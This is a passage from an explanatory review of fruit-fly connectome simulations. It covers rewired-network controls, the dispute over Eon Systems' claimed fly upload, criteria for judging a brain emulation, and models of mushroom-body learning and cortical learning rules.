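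The random draws show that the rhythm does not depend on finely tuned neurons, but not whether it depends on the fly's particular wiring, because many other networks might also oscillate. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, tested whether the wiring matters using the leg circuits of two male flies, one from MaleCNS and one from an earlier map of the nerve cord called MANC. For each fly, they built 30 rewired controls in six families that preserve progressively more of the original wiring. The loosest family keeps only the total number of connections. The strictest also keeps the number of connections each neuron has and the number between groups of neurons defined by leg, side of the body and developmental origin.

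Every network received the same steady stimulus through DNg100. The researchers searched the same 132 combinations of overall settings for each network, so tuning did not favour the real wiring. Rhythm was common, with nine of the 30 rewired MaleCNS networks and 14 of the 30 MANC ones at least as rhythmic as the real network.

Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns, since a leg cannot bend and straighten at the same time. Guan and colleagues measured this with a score S, averaged over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups:

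S = (1/20) Σ G<sub>p</sub> × (−ρ<sub>p</sub>)

Here ρ<sub>p</sub> is the correlation between motor neuron activity for the two muscle groups in pair p, and G<sub>p</sub> is 1 if both groups are active enough to compare and 0 if not. Perfect alternation in every pair would give a score of 1, and a negative score means opposing muscles tend to contract together.

The real MaleCNS network scored 0.31, and none of its rewired versions scored more than 0.14. The real MANC network scored 0.17, and its rewired versions scored at most 0.08. These scores are well below 1 partly because many muscle groups never became active. In MaleCNS, only nine of the 20 pairs contributed. Coordination was strongest at the joint between the leg and the body, with a score of 0.71.

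This may be because neurons in the real networks tend to excite one muscle of an opposing pair while inhibiting the other, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago. Guan and colleagues looked at the neurons that influence both muscles of a pair, either directly or through one neuron in between. In the real networks, 88 and 83 per cent of that influence pushed the two muscles in opposite directions, compared with 16 to 49 per cent in the rewired networks.

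They then tested the idea by swapping inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, without changing the number of inputs each one received. Coordination disappeared in both flies, and the muscles that stayed active tended to contract together. Coordination also disappeared in a stricter version of the experiment that barely changed the total excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received. Similar swaps among the motor neurons of a single muscle group left 81 to 96 per cent of the original score. In these models, coordination therefore depends on which of the two opposing muscles an input goes to.

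This result calls for some caution because the model has no body or sensory feedback, and nobody has yet compared its muscle timing with recordings from walking flies. The result also depends on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. When Guan and colleagues assumed that it excites them, in earlier, shorter simulations, the real wiring lost its advantage over the rewired networks that preserved developmental origin. The assumption also matters in Shiu and colleagues' brain model, where bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding if glutamate is excitatory.

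A rewired control tests whether a network with the same general statistics but different partners would do the same thing. If it would, as with the leg rhythm, the behaviour is no evidence that the exact wiring matters. If it would not, something that the shuffle destroyed matters, and the result is more informative the more the shuffle kept. Shiu and colleagues found that sugar drove MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 after they shuffled the connection weights. Their shuffle kept little beyond the overall distribution of weights, so this is an easy test to pass. The stricter families of controls in the walking study rule out many more alternative explanations.

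Controls are especially important when researchers train the link between a network and a body, because training can make up for the wrong wiring. Minnick and colleagues cite a study in which a trained decoder connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, which then walked like a fly.

A model can outperform a rewired control and still be wrong. When DNa02 fires on one side of the real BANC network, leg activity shifts to that side, which does not happen in the rewired network. This result depends on the exact wiring, yet the simulated fly turns the wrong way.

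## Has a fly been uploaded, and what would show it?

No one has yet uploaded a fly in the usual sense, which is to move an individual's mind into a computer by emulating its brain. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had built a simulated fly in which a model of the brain only chose between a few behaviours, and separate software carried them out. The dispute over Eon's fly, and the experiments that followed, make it much clearer what evidence would show that a fly had been uploaded.

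### Eon's virtual fly

Eon's video shows a fly following invisible taste cues towards slices of banana. Dust builds up on its body, so it stops to groom, then walks on and starts to eat. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days after the announcement, the team assembled the fly mainly from parts other researchers had published. The brain is the model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system predicts what the fly's visual neurons would do.

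The software runs in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world stimulates the matching sensory neurons. Dust, for example, stimulates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond over 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few chosen neurons that carry commands out of the brain. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, MN9 controls feeding, and another set of descending neurons controls grooming.
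4. Controllers turn these commands into movements of the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Controllers produce much of the movement a viewer sees. For walking, Eon slightly modified a NeuroMechFly controller that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. When oDN1 fires, the controller receives an instruction to go forward and computes how to move the six legs. In a living fly the nerve cord does this, but the FlyWire map stops at the neck. Eon compares the method to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but the gait that may impress a viewer comes from the controller, not the connectome.

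But Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He credited this to the connections, their synapse counts, their signs and the simple neuron model, but did not include the controllers. The 91 per cent appears to come from Shiu and colleagues' earlier study, in which experiments confirmed that share of the predictions from a brain model with no body. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

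Andregg did mention that the team could not trace the real motor neurons, and that the fly cannot form long-term memories because its synapses never change. The technical account lists several more limitations. The visual system's activity is "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. A looming threat activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not yet given the body an escape response. The team set by hand how strongly a neuron's firing turns the fly. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing, although all of them change how a real fly responds to the same taste. Eon Systems concludes that the results do not yet prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

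Shiu told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying there are different levels of uploading. But on that view, Shiu's 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body, and "upload" no longer distinguishes an emulation from any other model that uses a connectome.

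### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body can hide the brain model's mistakes. A controller that can already balance and walk can turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step. The virtual world may also have been so simple that there was only one sensible thing to do. The glowing neurons in the video belong to the visual model, but a different model triggers the behaviour.

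A short script could produce much the same video by having the controllers groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. The script would contain no neurons, so the video can't show that the simulated neurons matter.

Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model does better than a random network. Accounts of the method also differ on what Eon trained. The Transmitter reports that the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to connect the parts, whereas Eon describes trained controllers in the body and hand-chosen links between them and the brain.

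About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed how much a trained link between a connectome and a body can do. In *The digital sphinx*, they joined a worm's connectome to a fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this network, using reinforcement learning to make the legs move like those of real walking flies.

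The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though its brain was taken from a worm, which has 302 neurons and doesn't have legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. They argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning happened in the part of the model that reads the worm's neurons.

They did not test that claim, however, and reviewers for the journal eLife asked them to. One reviewer suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Two others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so training may have converted a real rhythm in the worm's wiring into steps, in which case the wiring would be contributing something. The trick might also fail for behaviours less repetitive than walking, such as navigating by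 sight. One of them raised the harder problem of how the researchers would have found out whether their model meant anything if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections, instead of a model they knew from the start was absurd.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly. Eon chose descending neurons whose roles biologists had already established, so its brain model could at least have made the fly groom at the wrong time. In both, though, a trained component produces the walking. The sphinx experiment proves that a body can walk realistically with the wrong brain, so realistic walking cannot show that the brain is right.

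Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a few minutes of a fly walking and eating hold even less.

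### The flies that played Doom

A second wave of virtual flies appeared after the MaleCNS team released its connectome on 3 September 2026. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a simulation of the full network controlling a fly in the game Minecraft. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that events in the game stimulated the network, and the resulting activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed or looked for food. Within a week, *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported on versions that played the shooting game Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

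In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, and the developer's software converted neural activity into button presses. According to Gizmodo, damage to the player also stimulated two dopamine cells, the kind of neuron that signals punishment and reward in a real fly. The network can learn from this only if the model also has a rule for how dopamine changes its synapses. In the Mario video, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

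Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others, and it made little use of its visual input. Some projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, much as in the sphinx. Others adjusted the connectome's own weights until the network played well. In both cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". Participants similarly told Huxiu that they had combined a wiring diagram with their own rules and had not copied a mind.

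### A fly with replaceable muscles

*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, November 2026) comes closer to showing what a connectome can do for a body. Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, ran both BANC and MaleCNS with Shiu and colleagues' neuron model and linked the leg motor neurons to the joints through a fixed map that involved no learning. Muñoz Arias then replaced the actuators, the parts that turn a motor neuron's spikes into force, with four kinds: a simple source of turning force, a motor acting through a spring, a pair of model muscles that can only pull, and a geared electric motor. Different settings and mixtures gave 20 bodies for each connectome.

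The main test was a reflex. If someone pushes a fly's leg joint, sensors in the leg excite the motor neurons that resist the push. Muñoz Arias measured this with a ratio:

held ratio = movement of the joint with actuators on / movement with actuators off

A ratio of 0.7 means the joint moved 30 per cent less when the fly could resist. The reflex counted as surviving if the typical ratio was below 0.9 and at least half the tested joints and directions showed a clear effect. It survived in all 20 bodies with the MaleCNS network and in 19 of 20 with BANC. The one body in which it failed had electric motors at one joint of each leg and muscles everywhere else. The reflex returned when every joint had an electric motor, so the mismatch between neighbouring joints probably caused the failure.

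More complex behaviour needed help:

| Behaviour | Without an added controller | With an added controller |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the mouthparts to sugar | Worked in all 10 runs | Not needed |
| Resisting a push | Worked in 39 of 40 bodies | Not needed |
| Walking on six legs | The fly tipped over | The fly walked, with three types of descending neuron setting speed and direction |
| Free flight | The fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second | The fly flew, and one type of descending neuron could turn it |

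The simulated fly's walking speed depended on its actuators, ranging from about 5 millimetres a second with the model muscles to 14 with the simplest actuator. These speeds are weak evidence about the wiring, because the added controller moved the legs without using the leg motor neurons.

The leg rhythm also depended heavily on how the neurons were modelled. In the spiking model, at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs produced a rhythm. Muñoz Arias then switched to Pugliese and colleagues' model, in which each neuron has a smoothly changing firing rate instead of separate spikes. With the same wiring, an average of about five of the six leg circuits oscillated in MaleCNS and three in BANC, but the six legs still did not coordinate.

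Muñoz Arias concludes that the wiring supplies reflexes, rhythms and commands, but not the coordination that turns them into behaviour. That describes these models well, but it may understate what a real fly's wiring does, because the models lack neuromodulators and most gap junctions. The simulated body may also be wrong. In free flight, its rotation died out about four times as fast as a real fly's, which changes what a nervous system has to do to keep it upright.

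### Tests for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. The cases so far suggest several.

The most basic check is whether the interface between brain and body, rather than the brain itself, produces the behaviour. The builders should fix the interface in advance, keep it as simple as possible, and try replacing the brain with something trivial. Muñoz Arias tried such a replacement in a rebuilt version of Minnick and colleagues' odour task, in which the network supplies only the valence and a hand-written rule controls the turning.

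| Network | Odour sources reached (of 32), using the network's own valence | Sources reached with valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Main mushroom-body neurons removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The second column shows that any network can navigate if it gets the right valence, although the first column seems to show that navigation depends on the fly's exact wiring. With the odour rule switched off, the fly with real wiring had a normal valence but reached only 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, but the result agrees with the fixed-valence test by Minnick and colleagues.

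Replaying the fly's commands with its senses disconnected is also a useful test. Muñoz Arias built another BANC fly that steered only through descending neurons, with no odour rule. It reached 5.0 sources, more than both the shuffled network and the random walk. But a replay of its movements from a different starting direction reached 4.4, a difference well within chance, so the fly's score came from a lucky path rather than from following a smell.

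Rewired controls are another requirement, but they have to be fair. Modellers often adjust the neurons' unknown properties until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. This favours the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. Suppose that each network succeeds, with a score of 1, in half of all possible settings, and fails, with a score of 0, in the rest. If the two are independent, four outcomes are equally common:

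| Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Does the modeller keep this setting? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | No |

In the settings the modeller keeps, the real wiring averages 1 and the shuffled wiring averages 0.5, and this whole gap comes from the choice of settings.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows that a model's settings can determine whether real wiring outperforms shuffled wiring. Liu compared real and shuffled connections from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons, in a model that had to remember 60 odours. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher on accuracy both when the two versions used settings tuned for the real one and when Liu tuned each version separately. But it scored 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with data from living flies. At the mix of active Kenyon cells that imaging suggests, the model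 with real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be wrong in some way.

The fly's separation of dopamine signals for reward and punishment, however, improved learning under all three methods. So Liu does not rule out strong claims about wiring, but makes clear that a modeller should tune each network separately, stay within measured values, and check that the model still works at those values.

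The number of controls also matters. If the real network is no different from five shuffled ones, it still has a one in three chance of scoring highest or lowest. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single result of this kind only as an indication. With 39 shuffled networks, the chance would fall to one in 20.

An emulation should also match recordings of a living brain, including recordings its builders did not use to fit it. Carboncopies Foundation, for example, asks whether a digital fly's internal compass activity matches a real fly's. A digital fly that reached food faster than a real one would be a worse emulation if its neurons fired in the wrong patterns. This test is currently hard to run. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same animal, and that recordings alone often fit several models equally well.

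Silencing or activating neurons can distinguish such models, because an emulation should respond as a real fly does. The test is informative only for neurons whose roles the builders did not assign. For example, silencing oDN1 would slow Eon's simulated fly, but only because the team made oDN1 control its speed.

Minnick and colleagues have generated many predictions that such a test could use. In an arena with three odour sources, their simulated fly reached none without its mushroom body, but reached 2.55 on average when they removed the same number of neurons at random. It did almost as well after losing 20 per cent of its neurons at random. When they removed the 1 per cent with the most synapses, the leg motor neurons went nearly silent and the fly reached none of the sources. These results describe only the model until someone compares them with experiments on living flies.

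Finally, an emulation has to learn what the animal would learn from the same experiences. Eon's fly fails this test because its connections are fixed. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens certain mushroom-body synapses when a punishment signal arrives. After training with an odour, none of 20 flies reached its source. Punishment without the odour had the same effect, because the model's overactive Kenyon cells fired whether or not an odour was present, so this result doesn't show that the flies had linked the odour to punishment. In the version with weaker synapses in the smell pathway, flies avoided the odour only if it had been paired with punishment.

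To count as the upload of a particular fly, a copy would also need that fly's memories. Researchers could test this by training two flies to avoid different smells, then mapping both brains. If the copies are uploads, each should avoid the smell its original learned to avoid, without further training.

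## Does the wiring diagram show how a brain learns?

The fly's wiring diagram shows where in the brain a fly learns and which signals can reach those places, but it does not show the plasticity rule, which describes how connections change with experience. Researchers who have made simulated flies learn took this rule from experiments on living flies and added it to the map. The missing rule would be a more serious problem for a copy of a human brain, since people acquire most of their abilities by learning.

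### The mushroom body

A fly that gets electric shocks while it smells an odour will later avoid that odour, and a fly that gets sugar instead will approach it. Both kinds of learning depend on the mushroom body.

Smell begins with receptor neurons, most of which have a single type of odour receptor. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that all the neurons with the same receptor send their fibres to the same cluster, one of 51 in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons then carry the signal to the Kenyon cells. In Liu's model of the FlyWire mushroom body, 685 projection neurons connect to 5,177 Kenyon cells, which converge on only 96 output neurons.

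*The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (Lazar and Zhou, 2026), a review of the fly's sense of smell, describes the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells as largely random. An odour therefore excites a fairly arbitrary set of Kenyon cells. The inhibitory neuron APL keeps this set small by receiving signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibiting them in return. Because each odour activates only a few Kenyon cells, an arrangement called a sparse code, a fly can change its response to one odour without much affecting its response to another.

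The Kenyon cells' fibres run through 15 compartments. In each one they meet dopamine neurons, and output neurons that push the fly towards approach or avoidance. When a punishment or reward triggers dopamine release in a compartment, the dopamine weakens the synapses there from recently active Kenyon cells onto the output neurons.

The dopamine neurons usually train flies to do the opposite of what the output neurons in the same compartment promote. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, for example, activating one output neuron attracted flies, but flies learned to avoid an odour when it was paired with dopamine in the same compartment. Punishment therefore removes some of an odour's attraction. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* describes the reverse for reward, where dopamine weakens the synapses onto output neurons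 that promote avoidance.

Recordings from living flies support this account. In *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving 12 shocks, then another for a minute without shocks. After this training, an output neuron that promotes approach responded more weakly to the odour paired with shocks.

### One learning trial

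*A behavioral architecture for realistic simulations of Drosophila larva locomotion and foraging* includes a simple version of the rule:

Δw = −α × e × R

Here Δw is the change in a synapse's weight, α is the learning rate and R is the strength of the dopamine signal. The eligibility trace, e, records how recently the Kenyon cell fired. It jumps to 1 when the cell fires, then fades to exp(−t/τ) after t seconds, where the constant τ sets how fast it fades.

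Suppose ten Kenyon cells each connect to one approach neuron and one avoidance neuron with a weight of 1. An odour's valence is the approach neuron's total input minus the avoidance neuron's. Odour A activates cells 1 and 2, so its valence starts at 2 − 2 = 0.

Let α be 0.5 and τ be 1 second. Half a second after cells 1 and 2 last fired, a shock releases dopamine (R = 1) onto the approach neuron's synapses. Their trace has faded to exp(−0.5) = 0.61, so each of the two cells' synapses onto the approach neuron changes by −0.5 × 0.61 × 1, or about −0.3. The other cells have not fired, so their trace is zero and their synapses stay the same.

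| Odour | Active Kenyon cells | Valence before | Valence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shocked) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 = −0.6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.7 + 1 − 2 = −0.3 |
| C | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The fly now avoids A, mildly avoids B because B shares a cell with A, and treats C as before. If every odour activated all ten cells, the fly would avoid all three equally. If the shock came after three seconds instead of half a second, the trace would be only 0.05 and the fly would learn almost nothing. After four trials like the original, the weights from cells 1 and 2 would reach zero, and a rule that can only weaken synapses could not restore them if A became safe again.

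### Simulated flies that learn

Minnick and colleagues used a similar rule to turn a simulated fly's approach to an odour into avoidance. Of the 15,523 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons, they allowed 8,377 to weaken, those in six compartments that living flies use to learn from punishment. Each connection had an eligibility trace that faded over about 200 milliseconds. Each fly had six training episodes of six seconds each, with the punishment signal on throughout.

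The approach neurons' output fell from 103 to 37 spikes per 50-millisecond step, while the avoidance neurons' output hardly changed. This lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, and the fly turned away from the odour. But the network as mapped changed nearly as much after punishment alone. Learning was specific to the odour only in the network with rescaled antennal-lobe synapses.

| Network | Training | Mean weight after training (0.513 millivolts before) | Valence after training | Flies that reached the odour |
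|---|---|---|---|---|
| As mapped | Odour and punishment | 0.138 | −0.33 | 0 of 20 |
| As mapped | Punishment only | 0.183 | −0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| Rescaled | Odour and punishment | 0.195 | −0.53 | 0 of 20 |
| Rescaled | Punishment only | 0.508 | 1.38 | 20 of 20 |

With no odour in the arena, rescaling cut the share of Kenyon cells that fired from 69 to 12 per cent, so the punishment signal had few active cells to act on. After rescaling, the odour still activated 68 per cent of Kenyon cells, because the team stimulated every odour receptor neuron at once. The behavioural test therefore shows that the fly distinguished an odour from no odour, but not that it could tell two odours apart.

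In a separate test without the body, Minnick and colleagues used pairs of odours, each of which activated five clusters in the antennal lobe. After training on one odour, the output neurons also responded less to the other, and how much less depended on how many clusters the two odours shared. When they shared none, the response to the second odour fell by 13 to 28 per cent as much as the response to the trained one, depending on the strength of training. When they shared four, the two responses fell by about the same amount. Living flies generalise between similar odours in much the same way.

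Most of what made the simulated fly learn came from outside the wiring diagram. The weakening of synapses is based on earlier recordings from living flies, and the researchers imposed the punishment signal instead of letting the model's dopamine neurons produce it. They also decided which synapses could change and how to turn the output neurons' activity into a valence. When they let every connection from the Kenyon cells weaken and added up all the output neurons' spikes, instead of subtracting the avoidance neurons' spikes from the approach neurons', 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour.

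*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added learning to the FlyWire map, using the same neuron equations. This model also had trouble in the antennal lobe, where nearly every odour produced the same response. Asis fixed this by making 44 excitatory neurons inhibitory. Only 0.7 per cent of Kenyon cells then responded, so Asis also multiplied the strength of their inputs by eight. Two models built on different flies' maps failed in the same place, so the likely cause is the missing electrical synapses rather than an error in one map.

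After 30 trials pairing an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. The avoidance score rose by 11.05 for the punished odour and by 1.43 for an odour presented without punishment. The same simulated brain then learned to avoid a second odour, reaching 85.5 per cent of the score of an untrained brain, and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

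Some of these results depend on modelling choices. Multiplying the Kenyon cells' inputs by six instead of eight roughly halved the effect of training on the punished odour. Asis also ignored connections of fewer than five synapses. When Asis included them, training made the avoidance neurons respond more strongly, which it had hardly done without them.

Asis also compared two plasticity rules on the same wiring. One only weakens synapses, which slowly drift back to their original strength. The other depends on timing: dopamine that arrives with or after the odour weakens a synapse, while dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens it. Both rules made a simulated fly slow from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2 when it smelled the odour. Asis then reversed the order, so that punishment came before the odour. With the timing rule, the fly slowed and then recovered nearly all its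 speed in each of four cycles. With the weakening rule, it recovered to only 0.95 millimetres a second the first time and never exceeded 0.32 after that. Asis has not released the code for this test, so other researchers cannot yet check it, but we would expect this difference from the rules themselves.

### Fast signals and slow changes

Most fly models have frozen weights. They can still hold a short memory in their activity, as the pair of mutually inhibiting neurons did by continuing to fire, but learning requires a change that lasts after the activity stops.

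Living brains change over many timescales:

| Timescale | What changes | Included in a frozen-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Yes |
| Up to a few seconds | Chemical traces of recent activity | No |
| Minutes to an hour | Synapses that hold short-term memories | No |
| Hours to days | Synapses that hold long-term memories | No |
| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist | No |

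In the fly, a molecule inside the Kenyon cells detects that an odour and a punishment have occurred together. *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons* identifies this molecule as an enzyme made from the gene *rutabaga*. The enzyme starts a chain of chemical reactions that alters the cell's output. An electron microscope image of the wiring does not show this enzyme.

In *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how long the changes last. They recorded spikes in more than 500 living flies, some for up to two days, using a protein whose glow depends on a neuron's voltage. After training, one output neuron responded less to the odour paired with shock for under an hour, and another, MBON-α3, for more than 24 hours. Blocking MBON-α3's signals impaired the flies' memory three hours after training,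 but not five minutes after.

The two memories also interact. Before training, the short-term output neuron inhibits the dopamine neuron that controls learning in MBON-α3. Early training weakens the short-term neuron's response to the odour, so it inhibits the dopamine neuron less, and the dopamine neuron can respond to the odour itself. Its dopamine then helps form the long-term memory. A model could have the right rule for each synapse and still get long-term memory wrong if it left out this sequence.

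Other conditions, such as sleep, affect learning over longer periods. According to *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific*, even a dissected fly brain shows one kind of plasticity only if the fly had slept at night and its synapses contained a lot of the enzyme CaMKII. A simulation that had to learn over several days might therefore need some equivalent of sleep.

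The rule may also be too simple for single synapses. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* examined the small swellings where a Kenyon cell releases its neurotransmitter. Pairing with dopamine reduced the calcium signals that trigger release in some swellings and increased them in others, even along the same fibre. The direction depended on how strongly each swelling had responded beforehand. The average weakening may be enough to predict whether a fly avoids an odour, but perhaps not exactly what an individual fly will remember.

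### Why one scan is not enough

If a scan of a dead fly's brain shows 14 synapses from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron, the connection may always have had 14, or it may have started with 20 and lost six, or started with ten and gained four. Researchers cannot tell from the count alone which of these happened, or what the fly was experiencing at the time.

Learning may not change the number of synapses in the mushroom body at all. Several lines of evidence suggest that it mainly reduces how much neurotransmitter the Kenyon cell releases. A connection with 14 synapses could then lose half its strength and still have all 14.

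Researchers could map groups of flies at different times after training and compare the averages. But synapse counts vary a lot between flies, so they would need many maps to detect a small change. They would also see only the average effect of training, not how each synapse's change depended on its own activity.

Repeated recording, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, addresses this problem because researchers can compare the same neuron before and after training. The method works best when they choose experiences for which different rules make different predictions. Asis's two rules, for instance, both predict a weaker response when dopamine follows an odour, but only the timing rule predicts a stronger response when dopamine comes first. An experimenter could record an output neuron under both orders and see which rule fits better. Researchers can also adjust a rule's constants until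 it predicts the recorded changes, then test it on training schedules they did not use for fitting.

Molecular labels could add information about what each synapse can do. Adam Marblestone heads Convergent Research, which supports E11 Bio's work on brain mapping with light microscopes. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that this method can show which molecules are present at a synapse as well as which neurons it connects. He added that such a map is not the same as knowing the synaptic weights, and suggested combining it with recordings of activity. A label might show that a synapse contains the molecules needed for a certain kind of change, but researchers would still have to observe when that change occurs.

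### How the cortex might learn

Researchers know much less about learning in the mammalian cortex, the outer part of the brain that people rely on for language and reasoning. This is partly because signals in the cortex pass through many layers of synapses that can change, so when the result is wrong, it isn't obvious which synapses to adjust.

Artificial neural networks usually solve this with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Consider a chain of two connections with strengths w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>. An input x produces activity h = w<sub>1</sub>x in the middle neuron and an output y = w<sub>2</sub>h. If the output should have been t, we can define the error as E = ½(y − t)². Its slope with respect to each connection is:

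∂E/∂w<sub>2</sub> = (y − t) × h

∂E/∂w<sub>1</sub> = (y − t) × w<sub>2</sub> × x

A positive slope means that the connection should get weaker, and a negative slope that it should get stronger. The right change to w<sub>1</sub> therefore depends on w<sub>2</sub>, the strength of a different synapse further along. Let x = 1, w<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and t = 2:

- If w<sub>2</sub> = 2, the output is 1 and the slope for w<sub>1</sub> is (1 − 2) × 2 × 1 = −2, so w<sub>1</sub> should increase.
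- If w<sub>2</sub> = −2, the output is −1 and the slope is (−1 − 2) × −2 × 1 = 6, so w<sub>1</sub> should decrease.

The neurons on either side of w<sub>1</sub> have the same activity in both cases, and the output is too low in both. A synapse that receives only this information cannot change in the right direction both times.

The mushroom body largely avoids this problem because its best-understood learning happens at a single layer of synapses, just before the output. These synapses correspond to w<sub>2</sub>, and the correct change to w<sub>2</sub> depends only on the error and the activity of the sending neuron. In the fly, the sending neuron is a Kenyon cell, and dopamine can supply something like the error. The fly therefore provides little evidence about how a brain might train many layers at once.

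In some theories, the cortex approximates backpropagation, for instance by using feedback connections to carry error signals from later areas to earlier ones. Marblestone thinks the cortex may use a crude version that works across a few layers.

Predictive theories are mainly about what the cortex learns to do. They propose that each area learns to predict its own inputs and changes when its predictions fail. Marblestone suggests that an area might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as what someone's lips are doing from the sound of their voice, or the reverse. A language model, by contrast, normally learns to predict only the next piece of text. Predictive theories are compatible with backpropagation, since the cortex could use backpropagation to improve its predictions.

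In an energy-based account, each combination of neural activity has a number called its energy, which is low when the activities are compatible. Suppose neuron A represents a sound and neuron B a lip movement, each with a value of +1 or −1, and the energy is −A × B. The energy is −1 when A and B agree and +1 when they disagree. If the sound holds A at +1, the network settles into its lowest energy by setting B to +1, and so infers the lip movement. It could also infer A from B. The network learns by lowering the energy of combinations that often occur together.

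Neuroscientists have observed a rule called behavioural-timescale plasticity in living animals, mostly in the hippocampus, a region next to the cortex that is important for memory. Many classic plasticity rules require two neurons to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. Under this rule, a single long burst of activity in one neuron can change synapses that are active several seconds before or after it. A mouse could use this to connect places it passes through a few seconds apart. It is unclear how much of the cortex learns this way.

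Marblestone says "no one knows" what the cortex is learning to do or whether it uses anything like backpropagation. Some neuroscientists think even the list of candidate answers is wrong. Marblestone cites György Buzsáki, who argues that researchers should develop new concepts from the brain itself instead of borrowing them from psychology and AI.

### Can a connectome narrow the options?

The main objection, which Patel raised with Marblestone, is that a connectome may not reveal the brain's learning algorithm. A connectome is at best like a set of weights, and engineers know how a language model learned because they built it, not because they worked it out from its weights.

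Marblestone regards a connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on existing theories, and doesn't claim that it would show how a brain learns. A learning algorithm includes an architecture, an update rule, a starting state and training signals. A connectome shows much of the architecture and some of the routes that training signals take. For example, it shows how many kinds of dopamine neuron there are and where their fibres go. Researchers can use these facts to rule out theories without working out what every neuron does. Marblestone also argues that one map would answer many such questions faster than separate experiments could.

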